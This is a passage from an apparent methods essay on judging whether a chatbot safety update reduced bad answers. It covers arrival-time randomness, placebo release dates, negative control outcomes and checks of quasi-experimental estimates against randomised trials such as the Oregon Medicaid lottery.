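| 5 days after it | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 20 days after it | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Suppose one group of users has a bad-answer rate of 1% and arrival times centred 5 days before the cutoff, while a second group of equal size has a rate of 3% and arrival times centred 5 days after it. If the update does nothing, the 20-day window would still show a false rise of about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the 2-day window.

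This reading also supports Knaeble and Kummerfeld's conclusion about the Crohn's study. If σ were three years, a patient whose arrival curve was centred five years after the midpoint would have a 92% chance of falling in the second half of a 12-year study, but only a 51% chance in a two-month study.

However, nobody can calculate μ or σ for a person who arrives only once, and the normal curve is an assumption. A real person's arrival curve probably has a peak every evening and a dip every night. A two-hour window around a 6 p.m. release would have a very large K by this formula, but it might compare people still at work with people who have just got home.

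K also depends on the assumption that people arrive independently. Suppose a news story will bring 10,000 distressed people to a chatbot either two days before a release or two days after it, with equal probability. Each person has an even chance of getting either model, and each person's arrival time varies a lot, but all 10,000 will arrive on the same side of the cutoff. The resulting error would average out over many hypothetical releases, but the analyst has data from only one.

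### How random arrival is in surveys

Political scientists face a similar problem when a terrorist attack happens during a survey and they compare the people who answered before it with those who answered after it. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, calls the main requirement for this comparison temporal ignorability, which means that the answers people would give with and without the event must be unrelated to when they take part.

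In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts gave their interviews significantly later in 18 of 21 countries. In France, each extra attempt was associated with an interview about eight days later. People who were older, less educated or without jobs tended to take part early. An event late in the survey would therefore separate people who are easy to reach from people who are not, and the two groups may well have different opinions.

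Some surveys are designed to avoid this by spreading interviews randomly across days. Muñoz and colleagues examined one such survey from Canada and one from the United States and still found relationships between people's characteristics and when they were interviewed, though weaker ones.

Chatbot users choose when to use the chatbot, just as people choose when to answer an online survey. Partly for this reason, Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, doubt that regression discontinuity can fix before-and-after comparisons of such data. They expect people who respond in the last hours of the working day to differ from those who respond an hour or two after it ends. A smooth trend line cannot remove such an abrupt difference.

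### Noise-induced randomisation

K requires variances that nobody has measured. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) offers a method for when researchers do know how much chance affects the score. The method treats each person's score as a true value plus noise, and uses the noise as the source of random assignment.

Their main example comes from 11,306 patients in South Africa with newly diagnosed HIV. Guidelines said that a patient should start antiretroviral drugs immediately if her CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, was below 350 per microlitre. The measured count varies with the blood sample and the machine. Of two patients with a true count of 350, one might get a reading of 340 and start treatment while the other gets 360 and waits. In their 2020 draft, Eckles and colleagues estimate that a patient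 near the cutoff would have a roughly even chance of qualifying if the laboratory measured her again.

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the noise. Another study had measured the counts of 553 people twice, and the differences implied a standard deviation of 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a fifth of the count.
2. Give each patient a weight, chosen so that the true counts, which nobody sees, are distributed almost identically among patients on the two sides of the cutoff.
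3. Compare the weighted outcomes, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the worst remaining imbalance that is consistent with the data.

By this method, qualifying for immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care about a year later by 11.1 percentage points, plus or minus 10.2. A standard continuity-based method gave 17.0 points, plus or minus 7.6. The noise-based estimate is less precise, but it doesn't depend on how smooth the outcome curve looks in the data.

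The more noise there is, the closer the design comes to a randomised trial, though it would only be one if the noise were unlimited. Without any noise, there would be no random assignment to use. Eckles and colleagues show that if the noise is normally distributed, an analyst who underestimates it gets a valid but less precise answer. They don't expect the method to work if the noise model is seriously wrong. They also exclude some designs, such as comparisons across a geographical border, because it makes little sense to treat a house's location as a noisy measurement.

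Knaeble and Kummerfeld think this method could suit Crohn's disease because diagnosis can take a long time. For a chatbot, the true value would be the time a person would usually have written, and the noise would be anything that shifted that time, such as a late train or a flat battery. A company could estimate the noise for habitual users from the scatter of their past log-in times, but it has no such record for someone who writes about a crisis for the first time.

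A bigger difficulty is that the noise must be unrelated to the outcome once the true value is fixed. A reading of 340 instead of 360 does not change the patient's health. But someone who writes at three in the morning instead of the next afternoon may do so because the night is going badly, and she will ask different things. Even if she writes on Wednesday instead of Tuesday purely by accident, Wednesday's news could change what she asks. A company could solve this by randomly delaying each account's switch to the new model, but it would then be running a randomised experiment.

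### Testing whether the two groups match

An analyst who cannot model arrival times can still examine who arrived. Local randomisation, the stricter version of regression discontinuity, requires that everyone in the window have the same distribution of scores and that the outcome curves be flat (Cattaneo, Frandsen and Titiunik, 2014, *Randomization Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design*).

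If scores are arrival times and people arrive independently, identical distributions are enough for Knaeble and Kummerfeld's equivalence condition to hold. K does not measure whether the curves are flat, which is the requirement that rules out drift caused by the news or the season. Every user could become more distressed as the week went on, and the equivalence condition could still hold perfectly.

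Cattaneo and colleagues choose the window using covariates, which are characteristics that the treatment cannot have changed. They start with the widest window and test whether any covariate differs between the two sides. The test shuffles the treatment labels thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the real one. If the lowest p-value across the covariates is below 0.15, they shrink the window and test again. They keep the largest window that passes the test along with every smaller window inside it.

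The threshold of 0.15 is higher than the usual 0.05 because the main danger is overlooking an imbalance. For the same reason, the recommended minimum is about ten observations on each side. With ten on each side, the test would detect a difference of one standard deviation about 80% of the time, compared with 60% at a threshold of 0.05.

They applied this to US Senate elections from 1914 to 2010, comparing states where the Democrats narrowly won with states where they narrowly lost. The covariates included past vote shares and state population. Elections decided by up to 0.75 percentage points passed the test, with a lowest p-value of 0.27. When the window was widened to 0.875 points, the lowest p-value fell to 0.08. The chosen window contained only 38 elections from almost a century of voting.

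For a chatbot, the covariates could be a user's country, account age, subscription and use in the month before the release. According to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, the procedure needs at least one covariate that is related to the score outside the right window. The first letter of a username, for example, will probably balance over any period, so it cannot show that a period is too long. Country is more useful, because the mix of countries changes with the hour and with national holidays.

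There may also be no window that passes. *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018), a review of these methods, advises researchers in that case to assume a different form of random assignment or conclude that they can't use the approach. Eckles and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that flat outcome curves are rare in real data, and that randomisation doesn't justify any procedure for choosing the window from the data.

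Large samples create a different problem, because the test can then reject a window over an imbalance that could hardly affect the result. Suppose there are a million users on each side of a release, and 50.0% of the earlier ones and 50.2% of the later ones are on a phone. The difference is almost three standard errors, so the test would reject the window. With ten users on each side, the test would miss most imbalances that mattered. At a chatbot's scale, it is more useful to estimate how large the imbalance is and how far it could move the bad-answer rate.

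Passing the test also only shows that the groups are similar in traits the company has recorded. The two groups may match exactly on country and account age even though the later one contains more people who have just lost a job. This matters especially for safety updates, because the conversations they target are rare. If 1 user in 1,000 is in crisis, a shift to 2 in 1,000 would double the number of crisis conversations but barely change the average account age.

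### Users who come back every day

Knaeble and Kummerfeld's patients each arrive once, but many chatbot users come every day, so they talk to the old model before the release and the new one after it. Chance doesn't decide which model these users get. Chance in arrival times matters only for occasional users, who may visit only before the release or only after it.

Bertoli and colleagues similarly distinguish always-responders, who would answer a survey in either period, from sometimes-responders, who would answer in only one. If researchers contact a random set of people in each period, the always-responders are alike on average across periods, and the remaining difference in composition comes from the sometimes-responders.

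Suppose that daily users account for 80% of conversations and get bad answers 2% of the time under both models. Occasional users account for the other 20%. Before the release, they also get bad answers 2% of the time, but publicity then attracts a different set of occasional users, who get bad answers 6% of the time. The overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.8%, although the update had no effect. Among daily users alone, the rate stays at 2%.

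Restricting the analysis to daily users therefore removes this kind of composition shift, but following the same people has drawbacks. In survey panels, which question the same people twice, taking part once changes what people think or report the next time. Bertoli and colleagues call this a conditioning effect. If people tend to repeat their earlier answers, the measured effect of the event will be too small. Waiting longer between the interviews weakens the conditioning but leaves more time for other things to change.

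Regular chatbot users bring habits from the old model in much the same way. Someone who has learned that it refuses a question may not ask it again for weeks, even if the new model would answer it safely. Users who have found a wording that gets past the old model will probably try it on the new one straight away. A comparison over two days would therefore measure how the new model performs with people who still have habits from the old one.

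The company must also decide who counts as a regular. If it selects people who were active both before and after the release, the new model has influenced the selection, because users it annoyed may have left. The company can avoid this by using only activity before the release, for instance by selecting everyone who wrote on at least 10 of the previous 14 days. It can then report how many of these users stopped coming, although it won't know what answers those who left would have got.

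Results for regular users may not apply to other users. Even without deliberate selection, a two-day window includes every daily user but only about 1 in 15 of the people who come once a month. Knaeble and Kummerfeld raise a related objection to noise-induced randomisation, using the example of newborns who get intensive care if they weigh less than 1,500 grams. Babies whose *measured* weight is very close to the threshold are not a representative sample of babies whose true weight is close to it. Intensive care could help the babies in the sample while having no average effect on all babies of about that weight.

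### Matching users, different treatments

Even if arrival were random, a change made at the same time as the update, such as a new hotline banner, would still distort the estimate. K would be very large and the balance tests would pass, because both depend only on the users and their arrival times.

Knaeble and Kummerfeld discuss this as a compound treatment. A clinic that prescribes a plant-based diet might also encourage exercise, or have a devoted nurse who gives patients psychological support. If so, even a random division of patients would not separate the effect of the diet from the effects of the rest of the treatment. The Japanese study is an example, since its title names the drug infliximab alongside the diet.

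In their view, the remedy is for an experimenter who controlled the treatment to confirm that nothing else was assigned with it. For a model release, only the company can do this, and it would need a record of everything else it changed that day.

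## Placebo tests on dates and versions where nothing changed

Outsiders rarely see what else a company changed on release day, but anyone with a long record of the outcome can test the method itself. The analyst picks placebo dates, on which the company released nothing, and runs the same before-and-after analysis on each. The true effect is zero, so any effect that appears is false. If falls of half a percentage point are common at placebo dates, a fall of that size at the real release date is weak evidence that the update worked.

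*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), a review of methods, calls placebo analysis the most widely used supplementary check. In the form it describes, the analyst keeps the real date and replaces the outcome with one the treatment cannot affect. With software, the analyst can also keep the outcome and compare two versions that behave identically.

### Choosing the dates

In May 2025 the Chinese social network Weibo began paying users for approved corrections to misleading posts. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, fitted a trend to the 90 days before the payments began, projected it over the next 90 days and measured how far the real figures departed from it. They then repeated the procedure at 19 earlier dates. For a model release, the steps would be:

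1. Fix the window, the trend and the statistical method.
2. List earlier dates at regular intervals. Lin and colleagues spaced theirs 21 days apart.
3. Drop any date whose window includes the real release or another one. On Weibo, every placebo window ended before the payments began.
4. Match the calendar. The payments began on a Wednesday, so every placebo date was a Wednesday. Where the outcome has a yearly cycle, match the season too.
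5. Re-estimate the effect at each date with identical settings.
6. Count the placebo estimates that are at least as large as the real one, ignoring the sign. Add one, and divide by the number of placebo dates plus one.

Step 6 produces an empirical p-value. The number of corrections rose 139.5% above the projection, a bigger departure than at any of the 19 placebo dates, so the p-value was (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05, the lowest possible with that many dates.

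Placebo dates come from the same series as the real one, so their estimates already include the effects of serial correlation, which formulas often understate. For example, the number of comments on Weibo's corrections fell 61.7% below the projection, and the model's 90% interval excluded zero when Lin and colleagues re-ran it with both 60-day and 120-day windows. But three placebo dates had larger departures, all of them increases, which gives a p-value of 0.20. Percentages somewhat understate falls relative to rises, because a count can't drop by more than 100% but can rise without limit. A 61.7% fall is proportionally as large as a 161% rise, so logarithms would be a better scale.

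A company that updates its model often will have few usable placebo dates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, on average about 73 days apart. If they had been evenly spaced, each gap would have had room for one placebo date with 28 days on either side. That gives about five dates a year and a smallest possible p-value of 1/6. With seven days on either side, about 25 separate windows would fit.

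An analyst can also use placebo dates to choose the window's width, or bandwidth. Kettlewell and Siminski (2020), in *Optimal Model Selection in RDD and Related Settings Using Placebo Zones*, propose testing candidate models where the true effect is zero and using the results to select the bandwidth. The selected model's errors on those dates will understate its real errors, because the analyst picked it for doing well on them. She should therefore keep some placebo dates aside for the final comparison.

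It is easy to miss that a placebo test's window includes data from after the real change. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compares features of scientific writing before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For em-dashes in AI papers, the estimated change in yearly trend was 0.47, 0.81, 0.96 and 1.18 at placebo dates in January 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and 2.35 at the real date. The real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons of this kind. The steady rise in the placebo estimates could mean em-dash use was already accelerating, but it would also appear if the placebo fits included data from after ChatGPT's release.

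A placebo test is only useful if researchers act on the result. An earlier version of *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) claimed that ChatGPT's release had shifted the language of conservative Reddit forums. The shift at the release date ranked at the 49.8th percentile among all possible cutoff dates, almost exactly in the middle. That version treated the ranking as a warning about the date but still claimed the effect. In the corrected data, the shift ranked at the 64th percentile, yet one regression on the daily figures gave a highly significant jump of 0.36 standard deviations. A regression can therefore produce a small p-value even when the date is unremarkable.

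### Dates that depend on the outcome

Regularly spaced placebo dates can mislead if the real date followed an unusual period, as a dispute about scientific productivity illustrates. Kusumegi and colleagues reported that researchers posted more preprints after adopting language models. They dated each researcher's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of that researcher's abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that a month with many papers is more likely to contain a flagged one. The month before has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet, and output after "adoption" looks high by comparison even if adoption had no effect.

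They replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find". This rule gave an average effect of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 in their replication using a real detector. Flagging abstracts at random gave 0.30, and running the detector on the years before ChatGPT gave 0.11.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that a matching placebo does not prove the true effect is zero. If language models do raise output, flags that tend to fall in busy months will often fall near the real adoption date and pick up some of the real effect. The false effect also grows with the share of papers flagged. Random flags on 10%, 20% and 30% of papers had given false effects of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, whereas the detector flagged about 15%. With random flags at the detector's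 own rate, the real estimate was about 0.12 higher than the placebo. Part of the published effect remains after this comparison, but much of it would have appeared without any adoption.

Safety updates can have the same problem, because a company may release one in response to a bad week. Suppose the share of bad answers is usually 2.0%, rises to 2.6% one week, and falls to 2.1% in the week after a hurried update. At placebo dates from ordinary weeks, the average change would be close to zero, so a fall of 0.5 percentage points would look impressive. At placebo dates that followed earlier bad weeks, the share might fall by an average of 0.4 points, because bad weeks usually end by themselves. The placebo dates should therefore follow bad weeks similar to the one before the real release.

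### Sixty-six launches that never happened

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, asked whether people stopped seeking advice from strangers once a chatbot could give it. Published estimates for various sites ranged from a 25% fall in activity to no fall. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer, on subjects such as tax and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. They also followed 29 support communities, where people want a human response, and six curiosity communities, where people ask questions for fun.

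They compared monthly posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from the same months a year later, which removed the seasonal cycle. The estimate for each group is its change in log posts minus the change in the hobby communities, so +0.05 means roughly 5% more posts relative to the hobby communities. They then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, with every window ending before ChatGPT's release.

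| Communities | Estimate at ChatGPT's launch | Placebo mean | Placebo range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 |
| Support | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 |

The informational estimate is well inside the placebo range, and the placebo mean is close to zero, so the hobby communities were a good comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.034 to +0.135 and rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Posts written by AI could have hidden a fall in human ones, but Ibrahim and Zaki used a text detector to estimate that the AI-written share had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more than in the hobby communities. By their calculation, the difference would have had to reach 5.1 points before their interval included the 8.3% fall reported by an earlier Reddit study.

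The curiosity communities are the best argument for placebo dates. They had been losing about 18% of their posts every year since long before ChatGPT, and all 66 placebo estimates were negative, with an average close to the estimate for ChatGPT's release. Without the placebo dates, that estimate, an 18.3% fall relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002), could have been mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT, especially since these are the communities where a chatbot could most easily replace people.

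Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that every group's estimate matches its earlier trend, but this fits the support communities less well. The estimate for those communities was close to zero, while the usual drift was +0.104. Subtracting the drift gives −0.122, a fall of about 11%. That is only one standard deviation of the placebo estimates, so it may well be chance. But if placebo estimates are usually positive, an estimate near zero doesn't show that nothing happened.

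Subtracting the placebo estimate is also risky when there are few placebo dates. In a longer comparison, of 2021–22 with 2024–25, the record had room for only one placebo window. For the curiosity communities, the estimate was −0.251 at the real date and −0.561 at the placebo date. The earlier decline in posting had probably slowed, but subtracting would imply that ChatGPT raised posting there by more than a third.

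#### Overlapping windows

The spread of the 66 placebo estimates can't be used directly as a standard error, because windows that start a month apart share ten of their twelve months. One unusual month, such as the start of the pandemic, falls in the earlier half of six windows and the later half of six more, so it can distort a dozen estimates.

Overlap can also make the spread too small, because estimates that share data tend to move together. If σ² is the true variance of each estimate and r is the average correlation between pairs, the variance among the estimates is on average:

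σ² × (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the standard deviation among them would be about 30% too low.

Ranks have the same weakness. With 66 independent dates, the p-value could be as low as 1/67, or 0.015. But at most three December windows can be chosen without any two sharing a month, so the smallest p-value from those would be 1/4. Lin and colleagues likewise treat their p-values as rankings rather than formal tests, because the Weibo windows overlap. Their study period has room for only three separate 180-day windows.

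Ibrahim and Zaki rely on the average of the placebo estimates, which remains unbiased. They also checked the five December windows, which share fewer months. The informational estimates for those windows had a standard deviation of 0.052, close to the regression's standard error of 0.048. This is reassuring, but five values are too few to measure a spread precisely. Even if they were independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.03 to 0.15.

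### Three Claude releases and a placebo month

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied a placebo date to model releases. The study followed a software company that wanted to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. During the study, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

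A comparison of all developers before and after each release failed the placebo test. When He and colleagues pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases, because AI use was growing throughout the company. They therefore tested whether developers who used AI in a given month gained more after a release than colleagues who did not use it that month, adjusting for each developer's usual output and accumulated AI use.

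| Release | Extra gain for AI users (log points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | +0.16 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.5 | −0.01 | not significant |
| Opus 4.6 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Placebo, August 2025 | +0.09 | 0.20 |

Neither the releases nor the placebo had a significant effect, but the test had little chance of detecting one. After Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had any month without AI use. The placebo's p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.24, so the result is compatible with no false effect and also with a false gain larger than the Sonnet 4.5 estimate.

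The placebo period was also contaminated by all three real releases, because the August indicator stayed on until the data ended in April 2026. If Sonnet 4.5 had made AI users more productive, some of that gain would have been attributed to the fake August release. Ending the placebo data in September would have made the test cleaner, but it would have left only two months of data after the fake release.

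The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as better automated code review. The company's records did not show which model a developer was using, so a release date was only the earliest that someone could have switched.

### Two versions of the same app

Keen users install a new version of a phone app first, which can bias a comparison of people on the new and old versions. *Model Validation And Bias Removal In Quasi-experimental Testing Of Mobile Applications* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a LinkedIn patent application, describes this problem. Paying members tend to update sooner and use the app more, so a new version can look good even if it does nothing.

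Their solution is to run the whole analysis on two nearly identical versions, such as a release that only fixes minor bugs and the version before it. The true effect should be close to zero, so any estimate is mostly bias. They propose checking whether the bias is consistent across several such pairs, then subtracting it from the estimate for a version with real changes. Suppose people visit 4% more often on a bug-fix release than on the version before it, and 5% more often on a redesigned app. The redesign then accounts for about one percentage point of the increase.

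The correction works only if the bias is the same in both analyses. Xu and colleagues say that the bias grows when the comparison covers a week instead of a day, so both analyses must use the same period. A heavily advertised redesign might also attract different early users than a bug fix would. The application contains no results showing how well the subtraction works in practice.

For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to put the same model, system prompt and filters through the company's normal release process again. The company would replay prompts to confirm that the answers had not changed, then estimate the "effect" on live traffic. A jump would be the effect of the release process itself, for example through new logging or a surge of curious visitors.

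On 17 June 2025, Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from preview to stable release without changing either model (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, *Gemini 2.5*, 2025). Flash would make a poor placebo because Google doubled its input price and cut its output price the same day. Pro would be a better one because its price stayed the same. But Google was due to switch off an older preview of Pro two days later, which would push that preview's users onto other models, so a clean comparison would have to end before then.

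The publicity around a real update is harder to imitate. If a company says openly that nothing has changed, as Google did, fewer people will try the new version, but if it advertises an unchanged model as safer, it deceives its users. A quiet re-release can measure errors from logging and deployment, but probably not the effect of an announcement.

### Outcomes the update should not affect

Even with a single release date, an analyst can check an outcome that the update should not have affected. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. Flu vaccination is the standard example, because healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which vaccinated older people had fewer hospital admissions than unvaccinated ones during the flu season, but the difference was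 almost the same before the season began. The vaccine could not have caused the earlier difference, when there was little flu to prevent, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

A good control outcome must have the same sources of bias as the real one, which *Negative controls and how to use them* lists as a condition for detecting confounding. For an update aimed at suicidal users, the rate of faulty code would be a poor choice, because a news story that brings in distressed people may not affect programmers. The rate of bad answers to people with eating disorders would be better, provided that the update doesn't change those answers too. A filter that acts only on messages about suicide probably wouldn't change them, but retraining the model could. Replaying eating-disorder prompts on both versions can settle this.

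The control outcome should also be measured in the same way as the main outcome. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* makes this point about medical diagnoses, and it also applies to a company's automated grader. If the grader became more lenient on release day, both kinds of bad answer would appear to become less common, but a control outcome scored by a different grader would not show the change.

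Suppose that bad answers to suicidal users fall from 3.0% to 2.1%, and bad answers about eating disorders, which the update did not touch, fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. If something other than the update lowered both rates by a fifth, the update itself cut the first rate by 12.5% (from 2.4% to 2.1%), not 30%. This correction assumes that the other influence had the same proportional effect on both rates, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

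He and colleagues used a control outcome to check whether AI-written code needed more repairs. Within seven days of merging a change with an AI label, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which faulty code should not cause. They were busier, and the estimated difference between the two increases was not significant.

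#### Jumps in traffic

A jump in the number of conversations at the release date is a sign that the mix of users may have changed. It doesn't prove that the analysis is wrong, because the update itself may well affect the number of conversations. To judge whether the jump is unusual, the analyst can compare it with the changes at placebo dates that fall on the same weekday.

She can then work out how much the newcomers could matter. Suppose that 2% of answers were bad before the release, and that traffic then grows by 10%. If newcomers would get bad answers 6% of the time under the old model, the overall rate without any update would rise to:

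(100 × 2% + 10 × 6%) / 110 = 2.36%

An update that cut everyone's rate by 15% would bring this back to 2.0% and appear to have done nothing.

### What a passed test leaves open

A placebo test can pass because there is no bias or because the data are too noisy to reveal it. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) warns against confusing the two, and adds that a failed test does not necessarily overturn the conclusion. An analyst should therefore report the interval around each placebo estimate. If that interval runs from −1 to +1 percentage points and the update's apparent effect is −0.5, the test has not ruled out a bias large enough to explain the whole effect.

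Tests on placebo dates also cannot detect another change made on the same date as the update, such as the launch of a hotline banner. Even if every placebo estimate were zero, the banner could still account for the entire fall in bad answers.

Researchers can test rival events separately when they happened on different days from the one under study. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of how Google's AI-written search summaries affected Reddit, tested three events that came before the summaries launched: Reddit's licensing deal with Google, a change to Google's search rankings, and Reddit's sale of shares to the public. The study treated each event as a placebo launch and compared ordinary communities with adult-content ones. Comments showed no significant change at any of the three dates, but the number of people commenting in ordinary communities fell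 relative to the adult ones around the share sale (p = 0.003). The three events came within a month of each other and each window covered 60 days, so the test cannot show which event caused the drop.

This approach fails when two changes always come together. Sonnet 4.5 came out alongside version 2.0 of Claude Code, the tool that many developers in He and colleagues' study used to access the model. There was no earlier month with the new tool but without the new model, so no placebo date could separate their effects.

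## Quasi-experimental estimates checked against randomised trials

Placebo dates show how often a method finds an effect where none exists. To test whether the method estimates the size of a real effect correctly, a researcher needs a case where that size is already known. In a within-study comparison, it comes from a finished randomised trial. The researcher hides the trial's control group, estimates the effect from the remaining data as if nobody had run a trial, and compares this estimate with the trial's result. Young and Dillon trace the practice to the economist Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme.

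Suppose that an A/B test of a safety update runs for a month. Among users who got the new model, the rate of bad answers falls from 3.0% to 2.0%. Among users who kept the old one, it falls from 3.0% to 2.6%. The test puts the effect at −0.6 percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison of the treated users gives −1.0. The error is −0.4, which is exactly the change in the control group. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, derive this as a general result for groups that randomisation has made alike at the start:

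before-and-after estimate − randomised estimate = change in the control group

The hidden control group therefore measures the combined effect of composition shift, simultaneous changes and drift. An interrupted time series projects the old trend forward, so its error is the gap between that projection and the control group's actual outcomes.

### The Oregon health insurance lottery

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer some uninsured adults Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. It drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000 and let the winners apply. Baicker and Svoronos used records from 12 emergency departments in the Portland area, covering 24,646 people on the list, of whom 9,626 had won. The only outcome they tested was the number of emergency visits per person.

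From March 2008 to September 2009, the losers averaged 1.022 visits each and the winners averaged 0.101 more, an increase of about 10%. Many winners never enrolled, and the estimated effect on people who got Medicaid because they won was four times as large, at 0.408 visits.

Baicker and Svoronos then discarded the losers' data. They calculated the winners' visits per person in each fortnight, which gave 31 points before the first winners learned they had won and 41 after. They fitted a line to each period, extended the earlier line forward, and added up the gap between the two lines over the 41 fortnights. The table shows four versions of this analysis next to plain before-and-after differences from the same data, with standard errors in brackets.

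| Analysis of winners only | Time-series estimate | Before-and-after estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple version | −0.280 (0.087) | +0.037 (0.012) |
| Adjusted for flu cases | −0.291 (0.104) | +0.037 (0.012) |
| Lottery sign-up weeks modelled separately | −0.069 (0.083) | +0.041 (0.009) |
| Each winner dated from their own notification | −0.228 (0.056) | +0.039 (0.012) |
| *Randomised trial* | *+0.101 (0.029)* | *+0.101 (0.029)* |

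A simple time series analysis in Oregon would have shown a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction, with insurance cutting emergency visits by about a fifth. The cruder before-and-after difference had the right sign but was less than half the size of the true effect.

#### Why the series misled

Before the lottery, the winners' visits were rising by 0.00024 per person per fortnight. Over 41 fortnights, that trend raises the projected rate by about a third. Based on the published coefficients, winners would have averaged about 1.37 visits each without insurance. The losers, who were the control group and received no offer, averaged 1.02. Almost 90% of the estimated fall came from the change in slope rather than a jump at the start.

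The winners' visits were rising partly because of how people got onto the list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, and Baicker and Svoronos think hospitals probably encouraged uninsured emergency patients to sign up. People who had just been to hospital also had a reason to think about insurance. The list therefore contained many people with a recent visit, and visits were unusually high in the last five fortnights before the launch. Economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip, although in Oregon the measure rose beforehand instead of falling. The name comes from job-training studies in which people's earnings had fallen just before they enrolled, because many had recently lost a job.

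A spike just before the launch distorts a projected trend more than it distorts an average, because it tilts the line. Suppose a company follows only users who were in crisis during the month before a release. As their distress builds, the share of their conversations that get a bad answer rises from 2% to 3%, 4% and 5% over the four weeks. They then recover, and the share is 2% in each of the four weeks after the release. The update had no effect, but a before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 3.5% to 2%. A trend line predicts 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% for the later weeks, so the time-series estimate is an average fall of 5.5 points.

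Modelling Oregon's sign-up weeks separately halved the earlier slope and cut the error from 0.38 to 0.17 visits. Baicker and Svoronos count this version as another failure and conclude that the choice of model matters much less than the choice of data. That conclusion seems too strong. The estimate of −0.069 does not differ significantly from zero or from the trial's result, so an analyst who knew about the sign-up drive would have found the result inconclusive instead of being confident in a wrong answer.

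The other adjustments barely helped. Flu cases did not predict emergency visits. Winners received their letters in eight rounds between March and September 2008, but measuring time from the date of each person's letter still gave an estimate of −0.228, so the staggered mailing was probably not the main problem.

An analyst with no control group could have learned from two tests that a break at the launch date would mean little. Baicker and Svoronos ran a test that searches a series for its sharpest break without using the launch date. It picked 31 December 2007, when sign-up was about to begin. Another test compared neighbouring stretches of the series and found 11 significant breaks before the launch and six after it.

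Longer records would not necessarily have helped. In yearly statewide figures, emergency visits turn sharply downwards after 2008 when the series ends in 2010, but the downturn disappears when three more years are added.

### Trials that a time series could reproduce

*Evaluating Health Interventions Over Time* (Svoronos, 2016), the dissertation behind the Oregon analysis, contains a second comparison with the opposite result. A trial in Uganda tested a campaign to get more people to use rapid diagnostic tests for malaria. The time series gave almost the same estimate and standard error as the trial, and changing the model made little difference. The Ugandan data also passed the checks for breaks that the Oregon data failed, and Svoronos sees no sign that people had selected themselves into the sample at an unusual moment.

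The largest set of favourable results comes from Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole clinics or hospitals, instead of individual patients, to the treatment. Fretheim and colleagues read 524 reports of possible trials, judged 89 potentially usable and obtained 19 data sets. Eight trials met their criteria, and one of these tested two interventions, which made nine comparisons. They covered the results in the printed articles with Post-it notes so they would not see them in advance.

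Each comparison used only the treated clinics from a trial, with one line fitted to the data before the launch and another to the data after it. The estimated effect was the gap between the two lines halfway through the period after the launch. In eight of the nine comparisons, the estimate's 95% confidence interval overlapped the trial's.

Only four of the data sets behind that score had at least six time points on each side of the launch, the minimum the researchers had set for a reliable analysis. The other five comparisons had three to five points before the launch, and most of their intervals were so wide that overlap is little evidence of agreement.

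Two of the four longer series agree well with their trials:

- An electronic alert prompted American doctors to record patients' undocumented medical problems. The number recorded jumped at once, while nothing visible happened among doctors without the alert.
- Norwegian doctors got visits from educators and computer reminders to prescribe a cheap drug for high blood pressure. Prescriptions of it rose immediately.

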